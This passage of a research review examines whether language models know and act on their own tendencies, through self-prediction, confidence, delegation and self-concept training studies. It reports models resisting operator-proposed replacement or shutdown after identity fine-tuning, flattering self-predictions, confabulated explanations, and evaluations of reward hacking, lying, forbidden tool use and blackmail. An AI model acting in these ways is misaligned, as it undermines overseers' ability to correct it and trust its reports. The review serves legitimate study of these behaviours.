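In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behavior more closely. They turned questionnaire statements into statements about how a model advises people, then wrote situations to test each one. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of them recommended the impulsive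 option more than half the time. For this comparison, the researchers used only situations that divided human respondents, so that a model would not count as inconsistent just for recommending an obviously right choice.

However, a self-rating at the midpoint of the scale isn't equivalent to favoring the impulsive option in half of the situations, because whoever writes the situations can make that option more or less attractive. Comparing how the models rank on each measure avoids this problem, and the rankings also differed. The models that rated themselves as more impulsive were often not the ones that gave more impulsive advice.

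### Predicting one's own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar ask whether a model can predict in which situations it will show a behavior more often, which avoids comparing how different models use a scale. They measure nine behaviors, including giving in to pushback.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects |
| **Capability** | Answering exam questions correctly |
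| **Reward hacking** | Choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points |
| **DiscrimEval** | Deciding differently about loans, jobs or parole depending on the applicant's demographics |
| **MASK** | Asserting, under pressure, something the model does not believe |
| **PropensityBench** | Using a forbidden tool as pressure mounts |
| **τ² policy** | Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer |
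| **τ² transfer** | Handing that customer over to a human agent |
| **Agentic misalignment** | Blackmail, leaking information or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat |

The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each frontier model with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted these as separate entries, for twelve entries in total.

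Each evaluation has several conditions, which for sycophancy are exam subjects. Suppose a model drops correct answers 10 percent of the time in history, 30 percent in law and 50 percent in physics. If it predicts 0, 10 and 20 percent, its predictions are all too low, but they correlate perfectly with its behavior because they rise in step with the true rates. If it predicts zero for every subject, it scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar separately measured how far the predicted rates were from the true rates. They left out cases in which the behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench test conditions.

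The researchers chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data, wrote down their predictions, and then scored the rest once. These are the average correlations on that second part.

| Who made the prediction, and from what | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
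| The model, from its own measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4), from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

A model could reach 0.24, which looks like modest self-knowledge, just by reading the test items and working out what an AI assistant would probably do. If it also had information about its own tendencies, it should predict better when the question is about "you" than when it is about AI agents in general. Instead, it did better on the general question by 0.03, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is an advantage of only 0.03 for the question about "you".

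When asked about AI agents in general, a model might imagine what it would do itself and answer accordingly, much as people often assume that others think as they do. Both answers would then draw on self-knowledge, and equal scores would not be evidence against it. To address this possibility, Blandfort and Pawar scored every model's predictions about itself against every other model's behavior. Predictions based on self-knowledge should best fit the model that made them. They correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models.

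Such a test can only detect self-knowledge if the models behave differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of predictable variation that is specific to each model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. For exam accuracy it was only about 0.04, because all the models do worse on the same subjects, so the failure of self-prediction there is little evidence that the models lack self-knowledge. The share was highest for the airline tasks, at up to about 0.97, but each correlation for those tasks is based on only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of what could become a long interaction.

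DiscrimEval is a better test because its model-specific share was 0.76, it has 33 conditions, and the models could see each decision in full. The questions about "you" and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the average behavior of the other models, a model's predictions about itself still correlated weakly (0.15) with its behavior. That could reflect self-knowledge or a way of reading the items that would predict any model's behavior.

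Another result shows how a model's own processing can affect its predictions without giving it self-knowledge. In their development data, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a different, named model would do on exam questions. The predictions fit the predictor's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model probably works on a question as it reads it, and how well that goes affects its prediction about any model.

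The most likely explanation for the overall pattern is that models have a generic theory of how AI assistants behave. They could have learned it from the many texts about AI assistants in their training data, whereas ordinary training does little to reward them for tracking their own tendencies. Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

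### The flattering bias

Models consistently predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their predictions for themselves were 7 points higher, so they were not simply choosing lower numbers whenever a question said "you".

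Models' predictions about themselves can be more flattering than their predictions about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. For reward hacking, the predictions about themselves were on average 2 points too low, while those about agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about agents in general removed most of the understatement, but the typical error was about as large (27 points, compared with 25 for the question about "you"). Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it did not have to pass the same test as their main claims.

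Models predicted less misbehavior when the question was more explicit. Given a general description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would reward hack 75 percent of the time, but it predicted 0 once the question specified that this meant picking a wrong answer for points. Wording also mattered on PropensityBench, where Llama 4 Maverick normally predicted 0 in every condition. When the researchers phrased the question in slang and added that models do this all the time, its predictions varied and correlated with its behavior at about 0.47.

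Llama 4 Maverick seems to have been withholding knowledge, though the slang worked on no other model. It may have been withholding its view of assistants rather than knowledge of itself, since questions about AI agents in general also drew varied and fairly accurate predictions on PropensityBench.

### Training a model on its own record

If models don't pick up self-knowledge from ordinary training, perhaps researchers can teach it to them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed that behavior. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 40 percent of the time and learns to report that figure, but the training lowers the rate to 25 percent. Its report now describes its old behavior. Retraining it on the new record could change the behavior again, so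 the report becomes accurate only if some round of training leaves the behavior unchanged.

The improvements were also narrow. Models that learned their rates for whole conditions got no better at predicting their behavior from the exact items, and models that learned to predict their response to a single prompt got no better at describing their general tendencies.

### Conditions that improve agreement

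*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by largely the same team as *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether the earlier questionnaires had been too general. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, and stated intentions to do something specific predict them better. The team therefore replaced items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with questions such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game. They tested 11 models on the same kinds of task as before.

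When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between models' answers and their behavior was 0.40 across three of the four tasks, about what researchers find in people. The best Big Five traits reached no more than 0.07. Including the fourth task, implicit bias, lowers the average to 0.25, because models made more stereotyped choices after stating a stronger intention to avoid bias. The team had predicted this reversal from research on people, but it means nobody could take the models' stated intentions at face value.

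The team then moved the questions and the task into separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty about confidence** | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| **Sycophancy** | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| **Card game** | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| **Implicit bias** | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared because the behavior changed. The models answered the questions similarly in both setups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one setup did not predict their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). Answering questions about a behavior seems to have led the models to adopt it. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive relationship overall between answers and behavior when the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link between answers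 and behavior in any of the other nine models.

These correlations compare each model with itself under different settings, such as the wording of the system prompt and the amount of randomness in its output. A model with a stable, accurate view of itself could score badly on this test, because neither its answers nor its behavior would vary much. The results show that asking a question can create the agreement it is supposed to measure, but they are weaker evidence about whether models have stable self-knowledge.

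Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied values rather than traits. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

When the models had to choose a side in both tests, agreement was often poor. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the first test. Mahajan and colleagues discarded those neutral answers and based the ranking on the remaining pairs. If a model has no preference between creativity and adaptability, forcing it to choose adds noise. But every model gave neutral answers to nearly half of the pairs or more, so the better agreement applies only to the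 pairs that were kept.

When the dilemmas included a neutral option, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They took the neutral option so often that few choices were left to rank. Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas. This slightly improved agreement for a few models and worsened it for others, including the Claude models.

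A correlation of 0.7 is much higher than any the models achieved when predicting their own behavior, but it may not come from self-knowledge. The 16 values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models, so a typical assistant's ranking of them might predict Llama's choices as well as Llama's own ranking would. Blandfort and Pawar include *Mind the Gap* among the studies that lack such a baseline.

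### A claim of mismatches in both directions

James (2026), in *Bidirectional Dissociation Between Self-Report and Behavior in AI Status Sensitivity*, claims that some small models change their responses when the prompt names another AI system, such as GPT-4-Turbo, as its source, but deny doing so. James also claims that other small models report this behavior wrongly, and attributes the change in responses to the named system's status.

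The measure compares two responses to the same prompt, one with a named source and one without. In James's *SSAFdetector* (2026), software converts each response into a list of numbers based on its words and calculates how far apart the two lists are. The preprint counts a difference of 0.12 or more as a sign of status sensitivity. It covers five models, six prompts and five named sources.

Language models rarely give the same response twice, so the measure needs to separate the effect of the source from ordinary variation. In the supplement to *Bidirectional Dissociation*, the figures for how much responses varied when the prompt asked for an evaluation but named no source range from 0.169 to 0.355. If these figures are on the same scale as the threshold for status sensitivity, two responses with no named source could easily differ by enough to meet it.

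James also compared all five sources in a session against the same baseline response. If that response was unusual, all five would look different from it. The supplement recommends averaging several baselines in future work.

The differences don't clearly follow the named model's status either. On a question about gradient descent, naming Mistral-7B, a small model, changed Llama 3.2 3B's response more than naming Claude 3 Opus or Gemini Ultra did. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the response, so the experiment also needed a neutral sentence for comparison.

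The evidence about self-reports consists of ten answers. James asked each model whether it treated prompts differently depending on their attributed source, and whether it was competitive with other AI models, and judged all ten answers wrong. But Llama 3.2 3B answered yes to the first question, which would be correct if the effect is real. James counted this answer as a failure because the model explained it by differences in tone and formality. Another model took "source" to mean books and articles. The second question was about competitiveness, which the measure does not test. The preprint therefore doesn't establish a mismatch in either direction, because it doesn't reliably show what the models did and its questions don't match what it measured.

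It is still plausible that models do not always behave as they say they do. According to *User awareness in frontier models*, Claude Sonnet 5 and other frontier models can report less confidence about their own behavior, and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. They rarely mention this in their reasoning, but a model that does not mention an influence might still report it if asked.

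### Evidence of unused self-knowledge

To show that a model has self-knowledge it doesn't use, a researcher would first need a self-report that is true and specific to that model. Suppose a model predicts that it abandons correct answers more often in law than in other subjects. This prediction would be good evidence of self-knowledge if it matched the model's behavior in separate conversations, and did so better than the model's answers about AI agents in general and other models' predictions about themselves.

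The researcher would then need a second task where this knowledge is useful, as when the garlic model could hand requests to another model. The researcher could let the model ask for a limited number of independent checks of its answers when users object. If the model asked for checks no more often in law than in other subjects, it would be reporting a fact about itself without using it.

Even then, the model might not infer that the checks would help. The researcher could test this by stating in the prompt that the model tends to give up correct answers in law. If the model then saved its checks for law, it could use the fact when given it, and its earlier failure would have come from not drawing on its own knowledge. If it still spread its checks evenly, the problem would be in applying the fact, regardless of its source.

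Studies that compare a model's self-description only with the behavior it describes have no second task whose result is independent of that behavior. In tests of whether a model declines questions it expects to get wrong, answering the questions is such a task, because declining a question doesn't change whether the model's answer would have been correct.

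## Do models act on what they know about their own limits?

A model's chance of answering a question correctly is a better subject than its personality for testing both what the model reports about itself and whether it uses that knowledge. A researcher can grade the model's answer, ask how sure it was, and separately observe whether it answers, declines, or passes the question to a person or a tool. Which of these options is best depends on how likely the model is to be right.

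*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models and concluded that they partly know their limits but don't act on them. However, other experiments, which compared a model's confidence with its choices one question at a time, found that models do act on this knowledge, although often weakly and with a confidence cutoff in the wrong place.

### Ignoring confidence and misplacing the cutoff

In one of Wang's tests, a model gains 3 points for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 1 for skipping. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. That is more than the 1 point for skipping whenever p is above 0.5, so the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure.

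Here are ten invented questions with the confidence a model states for each, and the choices of two models that depart from this rule.

| Stated confidence | Average points for answering | Payoff rule | Cautious model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8 | Answer | Answer | Skip |
| 90% | 2.6 | Answer | Answer | Skip |
| 85% | 2.4 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 75% | 2.0 | Answer | Skip | Skip |
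| 65% | 1.6 | Answer | Skip | Answer |
| 55% | 1.2 | Answer | Skip | Skip |
| 45% | 0.8 | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 35% | 0.4 | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 25% | 0.0 | Skip | Skip | Answer |
| 10% | −0.6 | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| **Expected total** | | **16.6** | **14.8** | **11.0** |

Both models answer three questions and skip seven, so the number of skips doesn't distinguish them. The cautious model uses its confidence to decide which questions to answer, but with a cutoff of around 80 percent instead of 50. The erratic model's average confidence is 58 percent both on the questions it answers and on those it skips. Its choices are therefore unrelated to its reports, so only the erratic model might be reporting self-knowledge without using it.

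The cautious model may be right to skip questions. If its answers are correct only 45 percent of the time when it reports 75 percent confidence, it should skip those questions, and the error is in its reported confidence.

A model that answers all ten questions may have a very low confidence cutoff for answering, or it may be ignoring its confidence. To distinguish these, the researcher could raise the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 9, which moves the best cutoff to about 83 percent. A model that uses its confidence should then start skipping questions, beginning with those it is least sure about.

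### Models that received their own scores

Wang first measured how well the 16 models did on 5,000 questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. The models faced the questions in five formats, each in a new conversation. Depending on the format, they could bet points on their answer, skip the question, choose between a harder and an easier one, call on a tool or an expert, or answer while software counted their hedges and caveats.

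The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model attempted on its own and got wrong, so parts it skipped or handed over don't count as failures.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its abilities | 0.600 |
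| The model sees its own scores from the earlier questions | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside software uses the scores to decide what the model may attempt | 0.143 |

The steep fall in the last row results partly from the setup itself. A failure requires the model to attempt a part from a weak domain, and the software is designed to take those parts away from the model. In a simulation where it took away all of them, the failure rate was exactly zero, as it would be for any model, regardless of what the model knew about itself. The rate would also be zero if the software took away parts from strong domains as well.

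Such routing can still be useful. Wang estimates that overall success would rise from 37 to 47 percent if whoever receives the routed parts gets half of them right. But the models would have got 39 percent of those parts right on their own, and the software makes the routing decision, as it did in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*.

Comparing the first two rows is more informative about the models, because the models made the decisions in both. Seeing their scores did not reduce their failures. However, this comparison only tests whether a model uses facts that someone else supplies, and those facts concern whole domains. A model could ignore a low score for arithmetic and still decline the particular sums it finds hard.

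The scores did have some effect. In a breakdown of 11 models, the share of parts they handed over rose from 10 to 15 percent once they saw their scores. With the added instruction, failures fell by a statistically significant amount, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that only outside constraint works. The experiment did not test the instruction without the scores, so the models may simply have become more cautious about everything.

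### How much the models knew

Showing that a model fails to act on its self-knowledge requires evidence that it has self-knowledge, and Wang's main measure of self-knowledge doesn't provide that evidence. The measure is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers, and neither accuracy measures confidence. Wang reports that the difference is positive for every model, but an absolute difference can't be negative.

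Agreement between the five formats is better evidence, because a model that can tell which questions are hard for it should bet less on them and skip them more often. For the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between formats ranged from −0.06 to 0.36 and was below 0.2 for all but one. These models may have had little self-knowledge to act on.

Wang also simulated handing over parts according to each model's own confidence. In one version of the tasks, handing over 49 percent of all parts this way reduced the failure rate in weak domains from 70 to 31 percent. Handing over the same share at random would have reduced it to about 36 percent. Confidence was therefore only slightly better than chance at identifying failures, and a model that followed it perfectly would still have failed often.

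The human comparison doesn't help answer the question either. Twenty people had a confident failure rate of zero, but they had also scored near the maximum on the earlier questions, so they had few limits to act on.

The paper's figures also conflict with one another. The 16 models' individual failure rates without any information average 0.655, not 0.600. DeepSeek V3's rate is 1.000, which would mean it attempted every weak-domain part and got them all wrong, but the text gives 0.937 as the highest rate. The main graph's title refers to 10 models, but its caption refers to 16. Wang puts the reduction from enforced routing at 76 percent in the abstract, 62 percent in a comparison with other benchmarks, about 60 percent in each of the two task formats that included routing, and 53 percent in a check on the definition of a weak domain. About 28 percent of the parts have missing data.

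Enforced routing greatly reduces failures whichever of these figures is used. The null result is more fragile because it rests on a difference of 0.005 between two averages, and the paper gives figures for the first average that differ from each other by ten times that amount.

### Confidence that predicts abstention

The strongest opposing evidence is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by a team at Google DeepMind. The team tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in several phases on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

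In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and the team recorded two kinds of confidence. Probability-based confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For stated confidence, the team showed the model its own answer in a new prompt and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

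The second phase added an option to abstain. GPT-4o used it on 57 percent of the questions, and its probability-based confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia.

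On the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77 percent confidence. GPT-4o resembles the cautious model in the example, except that no points were at stake, so there was no correct cutoff. The prompt also encouraged caution by telling the models that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

GPT-4o gained little accuracy from abstaining. It got 69 percent of the questions it answered right, compared with 64 percent when it had to answer everything, even though it skipped more than half the questions. Its confidence clearly influenced whether it abstained, but much of the variation in its choices came from something else.

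### Changing the confidence and the cutoff

The third phase used steering to test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. The team recorded Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining, and on 25 where it favored one only slightly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two average activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these without steering, 7 percent with the strongest steering toward confidence, and 67 percent with the strongest steering away from it.

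This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it may not represent only confidence. The team selected the 50 questions by comparing Gemma's probability for its best answer with its probability for abstaining, so the direction may also include a tendency to choose the abstain option. That tendency would change the abstention rate even if Gemma's confidence stayed the same.

The team's statistical analysis attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26 percent to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into choices. But the team measured the shift in confidence partly by the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the outcome it is supposed to explain. A steering direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, would provide a cleaner test. The team used the second phase because steering directions are supposed to come from the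 same context they are applied in.

In the fourth phase, the team told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold. This is good evidence that the model used self-knowledge, because it had to combine a number in the prompt with information about itself that the prompt didn't contain.

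GPT-4o's cutoff was still far from the instructed one. On the fitted curve, it is equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed threshold is T = 1.80c − 97.6, where c is its probability-based confidence in percent. At 80 percent confidence, T is about 46. So when GPT-4o was instructed to answer if it was more than 46 percent sure, it still abstained about half the time on questions where its confidence was 80 percent. It may not have followed the instruction, or its internal estimate may have been lower than the one the researchers calculated.

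Gemma's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt the other models received, it abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The team then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. With that prompt, Gemma's confidence predicted its choices. A researcher who tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma knew its limits but didn't act on them.

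Different models can't fully explain the disagreement, because *MIRROR* and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* both tested versions of Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 80B. *Causal Evidence* gave the models an explicit option to abstain on single factual questions and compared each choice with the model's confidence in that answer. *MIRROR* gave them longer tasks and compared their choices with their average accuracy in a domain. *Causal Evidence* also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions, too few to show how its choices related to its confidence. The sample therefore excludes the model most likely to have ignored its limits.

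### Stated confidence and probabilities

The Google DeepMind team also compared how well the two kinds of confidence predicted abstention. In all four models, stated and probability-based confidence each improved the prediction after the team accounted for the other, both when the models chose freely and when they had a threshold to follow. Stated confidence was worse than probability-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it predicted abstention better than this difference would suggest.

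These models' confidence reports are therefore connected to their behavior, unlike many of the personality ratings. The team collected the reports before the models could abstain, so the models were not simply acting consistently with a choice they had already made.

It is less clear that there are two separate confidence signals. Stated and probability-based confidence might both be noisy measures of one signal, consistent with the single-signal account. Each could still improve a prediction, because each would correct some of the other's errors.

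The team's probes of Gemma offer a rough test of whether stated and probability-based confidence reflect a single signal. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 percent in probability-based confidence. If the activations held one signal, and each measure were that signal plus its own noise, the two measures should correlate at √(0.39 × 0.58), or about 0.48. Other figures from the same analysis imply an actual correlation of about 0.35. This favors more than one signal, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

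Gemma acted on its confidence, but neither kind of confidence reliably distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A right answer had higher probability-based confidence than a wrong one 62% of the time, where chance is 50%, and a probe trained to detect correctness directly reached only 59%.

### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use self-knowledge without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and it aims to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability. Ackerman had already tested the model on the game questions and could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

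Most of the recent models acted on this knowledge to some extent. Ackerman compared whether a model chose to answer in the game, rather than delegate, with whether it had been right before. After he controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, the correlation reached at most 0.3. For models whose probabilities were available, he also measured how evenly these were spread over the options, which indicates uncertainty. This measure predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better. The newest in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

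Models also relied on cues that had little to do with their own abilities. Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the opposite direction from what the models' accuracy would justify. Several models, for instance, delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's evidence that models rely on a general theory of what AI assistants can do. It also means some of the remaining correlation could come from cues that Ackerman did not control for.

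Using confidence to decide when to delegate rarely improved the team's results. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate did better together than either would have done alone, by 5 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 9 on factual ones. Some models hardly delegated, even to a teammate who had answered every earlier question correctly.

An interim report on these experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows why a poor team score doesn't prove that a model ignored its confidence. On factual questions with short answers, only 2 of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating. GPT-4o delegated too little to benefit, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too much. Yet for most models, the choice to delegate correlated significantly with whether the model's earlier answers were right, on all the question sets.

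Grok 3 is the clearest case. It delegated far too often, but its choices still tracked its earlier accuracy on all four sets of questions after the researchers controlled for some visible cues. Like the cautious model in the example, it used its confidence to decide when to delegate, but its cutoff was badly placed.

### Anticipating an answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can use knowledge of what it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message saying that its answer was wrong, but not the answer itself. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. A control prompt says instead that the answer was lost and asks the model to choose again, which measures how often it changes its answer without being told it was wrong.

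Many models changed their answers more often than in the control, but at best about half as much as they should have. They might have succeeded by guessing at random, choosing implausible options or becoming generally more erratic. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

Grok 3 behaved differently in the two games. When it delegated short-answer questions, it sometimes added what it would have answered, and this often matched its earlier answer. In the Second Chance Game, it didn't change its answers to short-answer questions any more often than in the control. This looks like reporting self-knowledge without using it, though a model that writes "I would say 2011" may simply be answering the question rather than predicting its own answer.

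### Comparing delegation with stated confidence

Claude Opus 4.1 gave unreliable explanations of its choices in the Delegate Game when the prompt allowed it to explain them. It had received no feedback on its earlier answers, yet in one response it claimed to have got 22 percent of them right, and in another, 64 percent. It seemed to adjust the figure to fit the choice it was about to make, so its explanations are poor evidence of what determined its decisions.

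Ackerman also asked models how likely they were to get each question right. In most cases, the models' decisions to delegate followed their uncertainty on the earlier test more closely than their stated confidence did, and stated confidence depended more on visible signs that a question was hard. A researcher who relied only on stated confidence would have underestimated how much the models' own uncertainty affected what they did.

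However, the two tests differed in more than their instructions. The game prompt included 50 sample questions and the teammate's results, while the confidence question was asked alone. The confidence question may therefore be a less sensitive test than the game, which is the problem Shanks and St. John warned about. Ackerman also judged both tests against uncertainty in the model's probabilities. If stated confidence contains information that those probabilities lack, as the Google DeepMind results suggest, this comparison would treat that information as error. A fairer comparison would put the same 50 questions before the request for a confidence rating and score both tests by how well they predict right answers.

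## Does a model that is taught what it is act accordingly?

A researcher can train a model on recipes without garlic and then ask what it avoids. The researcher could also do the reverse, training the model only on sentences such as "this assistant never cooks with garlic". The test is then to ask for a recipe for spaghetti aglio e olio, which normally includes garlic. If the recipe contains no garlic, the model has acted on a statement about itself without being shown examples of the behavior.

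### Descriptions of fictional chatbots

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning first. This requires out-of-context reasoning, which means using information that was in the training data but is not in the prompt.

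The training did not work at first. After training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied correctly at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17 percent. Examples of other chatbots acting on their descriptions did not help without the paraphrases. The best score was 9 percent when the prompt identified the chatbot only by a label, such as its maker's name, which required the model to combine two descriptions.

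Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new words, but they improved less at acting on them. Acting on a description is harder than recalling it, because a model can remember what Aardvark does and still not know the calling code for Zimbabwe. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the models could report the descriptions without being able to use them. The experiment also did not test whether a model applies a description to itself, because the descriptions were of Pangolin and Aardvark.

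Later work found that such descriptions also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) taught GPT-4o that a chatbot called Axolotl uses words beginning with vowels, then trained the model on replies with more and more such words. GPT-4o picked up the habit more readily than a copy trained without the description. According to *Tell, don't show* (2023), statements influence a model even when they conflict with the examples in its training data, although the effect grows only a little with model size.

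### Five definitions of "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (October 2026), Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho used descriptions of the model itself. They trained models on five definitions of what "I" refers to.

| Definition | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The model's exact weights | When no copy of them exists |
| **Instance** | One running process and its current context | When that process ends, even if another one replays the context |
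| **Family** | The whole line of related models, past and future | When no member is left |
| **Goal** | The model's objective, whatever it is | When no system pursues it |
| **Preference** | The model's stable preferences, whatever they are | When nothing has them |

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about identity, and a language model paraphrased each one 11 times. Another model answered the originals and paraphrases according to each definition, which gave 1,200 short dialogues per definition. The model that had written the paraphrases then checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, or contained a value judgment or claim of consciousness. Hao and Ho produced 25 trained versions by fine-tuning five models with publicly available weights on these dialogues: gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B.

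In the main test, an operator proposes to end one of the five things, for example by replacing the model's weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The operator says that both options meet the team's requirements and lets the model approve or decline.

Hao and Ho report that, compared with the original models, trained models became more likely to reject the operation that would end their own "I", by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. But averaging the rejection rates they list for each model gives changes of +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points, in the same order. The published figures are much closer to the difference between each trained version and the average of the other four definitions.

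| | Replace weights | End process | Retire model family | Replace goal | Replace preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original models** | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 |
| **Weights** | **71** | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| **Instance** | 59 | **62** | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| **Family** | 5 | 3 | **82** | 33 | 41 |
| **Goal** | 11 | 4 | 38 | **69** | 64 |
| **Preference** | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | **91** |

The trained versions had the same kind of training and differed only in the definition, so comparing them still shows that the definition affected the choices, but not that training made a model more protective of its own "I" than it had been. For preferences, the original models were already so protective that there was almost no room for an increase. The averages for the original models are also unreliable because gpt-oss usually refused to answer. It reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses about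 replacing its weights. Without gpt-oss, the change for goal is about +15 instead of 0.

The rates outside the bold diagonal are evidence against a general rise in resistance, since 14 of the 20 are lower than in the original models. The family versions rejected new weights only 5 percent of the time, which fits their definition because changing one member leaves the family intact. The evidence is weaker for the instance versions, which also became more likely to reject retiring the model family and replacing the goal, although their definition gives them no reason to reject either.

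Another test provides better evidence that the models used the definitions. An operator proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model. The weights versions approved 74 percent of the time when the replacement was identical and 18 percent when it was unrelated, compared with 47 and 58 percent for the original models. A general wish to survive can't explain this pattern. Neither can a habit of declining whenever a prompt mentions deleting weights, because both proposals mention it. The instance versions, whose process would end in either case, rarely approved (11 percent for an identical replacement and 5 percent for an unrelated one).

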